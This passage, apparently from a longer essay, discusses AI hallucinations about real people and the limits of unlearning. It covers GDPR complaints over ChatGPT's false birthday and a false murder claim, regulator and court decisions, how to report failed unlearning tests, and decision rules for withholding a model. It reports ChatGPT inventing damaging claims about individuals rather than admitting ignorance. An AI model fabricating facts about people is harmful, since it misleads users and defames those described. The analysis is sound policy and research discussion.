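ChatGPT could also have avoided the false statements by saying "I don't know". The group complained that it gave a wrong date instead of telling users that it lacked the information. A model can say this without knowing the birthday, and the theorems about hallucination leave that option open. Deleting training data might not have helped, because the wrong date may never have been there. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is new information that the model generates, not a copy of a mistake in its data.

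### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. It also gives people the right to see what data a company holds about them and to have false data corrected. The law does not require any particular method of correction.

In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT. Its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) gives only preliminary views, which are not favourable to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, companies cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the rules. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports that the task force found OpenAI's warnings to users helpful but not enough to satisfy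 the accuracy principle.

OpenAI's general advice differed from its reported reply to Schrems. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* quotes the task force's remark that OpenAI suggests erasure to users when ChatGPT's technical complexity makes correction unfeasible. By the group's account, Schrems got neither correction nor erasure.

It is still debatable whether the GDPR covers such statements. Jansen thinks an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, a birthday that ChatGPT presents as fact would probably be personal data.

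### What regulators and courts have decided

There is no sign of a decision on the Schrems complaint. OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, which normally makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case, and the Irish commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The log still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

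In March 2025 noyb filed another, more serious complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children. OpenAI has since updated its model to correct the story, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, but noyb has not withdrawn the complaint and still listed the case as pending in about November 2026. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, though even fine-tuning might suppress the story without removing it.

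The Irish commission has settled a different complaint, from someone who wanted to know what data OpenAI held. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) reports that OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person, and that it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but not for every mention of someone. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. Like the change to the goblin reward, this would affect what future models learn without removing anything from existing ones.

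Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT's launch, but for other reasons, including lacking a proper legal basis for training on personal data. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds alone, without examining the alleged infringements (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). The court held that the Italian authority lost jurisdiction once OpenAI had a recognised Irish establishment. Christakis and Monga find that reasoning unpersuasive in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026).

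German courts have moved faster in cases against Google. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Munich court treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as the company's own words and held it liable for false claims in them. The ruling may not be final. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that a court in Aachen issued an interim injunction against false claims about a senior doctor in Google's AI Mode. Such an order concerns what users see, so Google could presumably comply by blocking the claims without changing the model's weights.

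By December 2026, European regulators had warned that impossibility is no excuse, but none had applied the warning to OpenAI's reply in a final decision.

### What a report should state

OpenAI could have replied more clearly by naming the methods it had tried and saying what went wrong with each. Research papers should be as specific. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. A report of a failed removal needs a few more details, which the table gives for Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning on historical dates.

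| Item | What to state | Deeb and Roger's test |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and origin | What the model does, and whether ordinary training or deliberate planting caused it | Correct answers about the years of twentieth-century events, learned in pretraining |
| Model | Name, size, and distance from the best current models | Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, far behind the best models of 2026 |
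| Methods, settings and budget | What the team tried, over what range, at what cost, and whether it used the trigger or the original data | Gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost at most 5% of accuracy on material to keep |
| Criterion | The test, its prompts, and the limits on the behaviour and on damage | Accuracy on held-back facts after fine-tuning on the other four fifths, relative to the original model |
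| Controls | What happens without the key ingredient, and whether the test can detect a known case | A model that had never seen the facts, for invented birthdays only; the test also detected birthdays known to remain in the weights |
| Sample size | Prompts, answers and training runs | 157 held-back questions |
| Result | The figure, including any damage | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy |
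| Claim | One of the four, with a date if it is present inadequacy | Recipe failure, for three methods |

The result is clear, but the test is too small to reliably distinguish two methods that differ by 5 percentage points. With 157 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction.

People who quote the work most need to repeat the last row. To show that current methods are inadequate, a team would have to test the other methods in use, including compute-intensive ones such as distillation, and date the claim, since one new method could refute it.

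A citation can summarise a table of results in one sentence: "With each of three unlearning methods, limited to a 5% loss of accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep, Llama 3 8B could still regain at least 88% of its original accuracy on facts from pretraining." Unlike "unlearning does not work", this tells readers that the result covers one model and three methods.

### Decisions that need no proof

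A developer doesn't have to prove that removal is impossible before holding a model back. Let $q$ be the probability that the treated model still has the behaviour, $L$ the loss that its release would then cause, and $V$ the benefit of releasing it now. If the alternative is simply to wait, and waiting costs only that benefit, the developer should wait when

$$qL>V.$$

If $q$ is 30% and the loss would be ten times the benefit, the expected loss is three times the benefit, and the model should stay unreleased. The calculation needs an estimate of $q$ for this model after this treatment. It doesn't depend on whether a better method exists or will appear next year.

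The decision to continue research depends on different numbers. Let $P$ be the probability that a working method exists and $s$ the chance that the next attempt finds it if so. Another attempt is worthwhile when

$$P\,s\,W>C,$$

where $W$ is the value of success and $C$ the cost of trying. In the earlier example, five independent failures lowered $P$ from 80% to 40%, with $s$ at 30%. The next attempt then has a 12% chance of success, so it is worth making if success would be worth more than about eight times its cost. For a dangerous behaviour in a widely used model, it easily could be. The same five failures can therefore justify both keeping the model back and trying a sixth method.

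The four claims support different decisions. If one recipe fails, that is a reason to change it and to distrust any model whose safety depends on it. If no current method is adequate, that can justify withholding a model, retraining it without the cause of the behaviour, or keeping its weights private so that the developer can suppress the behaviour again. If no method in a class can work under certain assumptions, that is a reason to stop funding methods in the class and to look for ways to avoid those assumptions. For example, a developer who expects deletion requests could keep records of the training data, which would avoid the limits on unlearning methods that use only the data to be forgotten. Giving up on removal altogether would be justified only if no method could ever work.

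Being unable to fix a fault now also does not excuse a developer from trying again later. OpenAI may have been right in 2024 that it had no precise way to correct one date in a finished model. But it has since trained several generations of models, each a chance to prevent the fault or to teach the model to admit ignorance. A company that says it cannot fix something should therefore say what it tried, what a fix would cost, and when it will look again.

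### Precaution and needless restriction

Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argues that if a system cannot produce accurate results about people, nobody should use it in the meantime to generate information about them: "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." The developer would then bear the burden of the missing method, which seems fair, since the developer, not the person described, chose to release the product. This view also gives the developer a reason to find the method. Bowman argues more broadly for precaution, writing that even a small risk of a global catastrophe warrants a dramatic response.

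But he also worries that fears based on misunderstandings of AI could lead to public or regulatory pressure that destroys the technology's benefits. Correcting those misunderstandings could prevent this. An exaggerated negative result can add to the pressure. Starace and colleagues warn more specifically that restricting research on deceptive models would leave people without the means to detect and counter them. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) questions whether the Italian fine was proportionate, given that it was not far below the €20 million penalty for Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

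Regulators can sometimes get results with measures that are temporary and specific. Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI, within weeks, to add a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The Cross-Border Data Forum article counts this as a success even though the later fine did not stand. The changes show that a company can often do more than it has been doing, but none of them required a new method of removal, so they aren't evidence that pressure can produce one.

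The case for restriction is strongest when the harm is severe and the developer cannot take the model back, as when it publishes the weights of a model with dangerous knowledge. A failed relearning test is then enough reason to delay publication. If a model falsely accuses a man of murder, blocking every answer about him is crude but clearly better than repeating the accusation, and the developer can lift the block once a more precise correction passes its tests. Blocking every answer about a public figure because the model gets their birthday wrong would be excessive if the model can decline to give the date.
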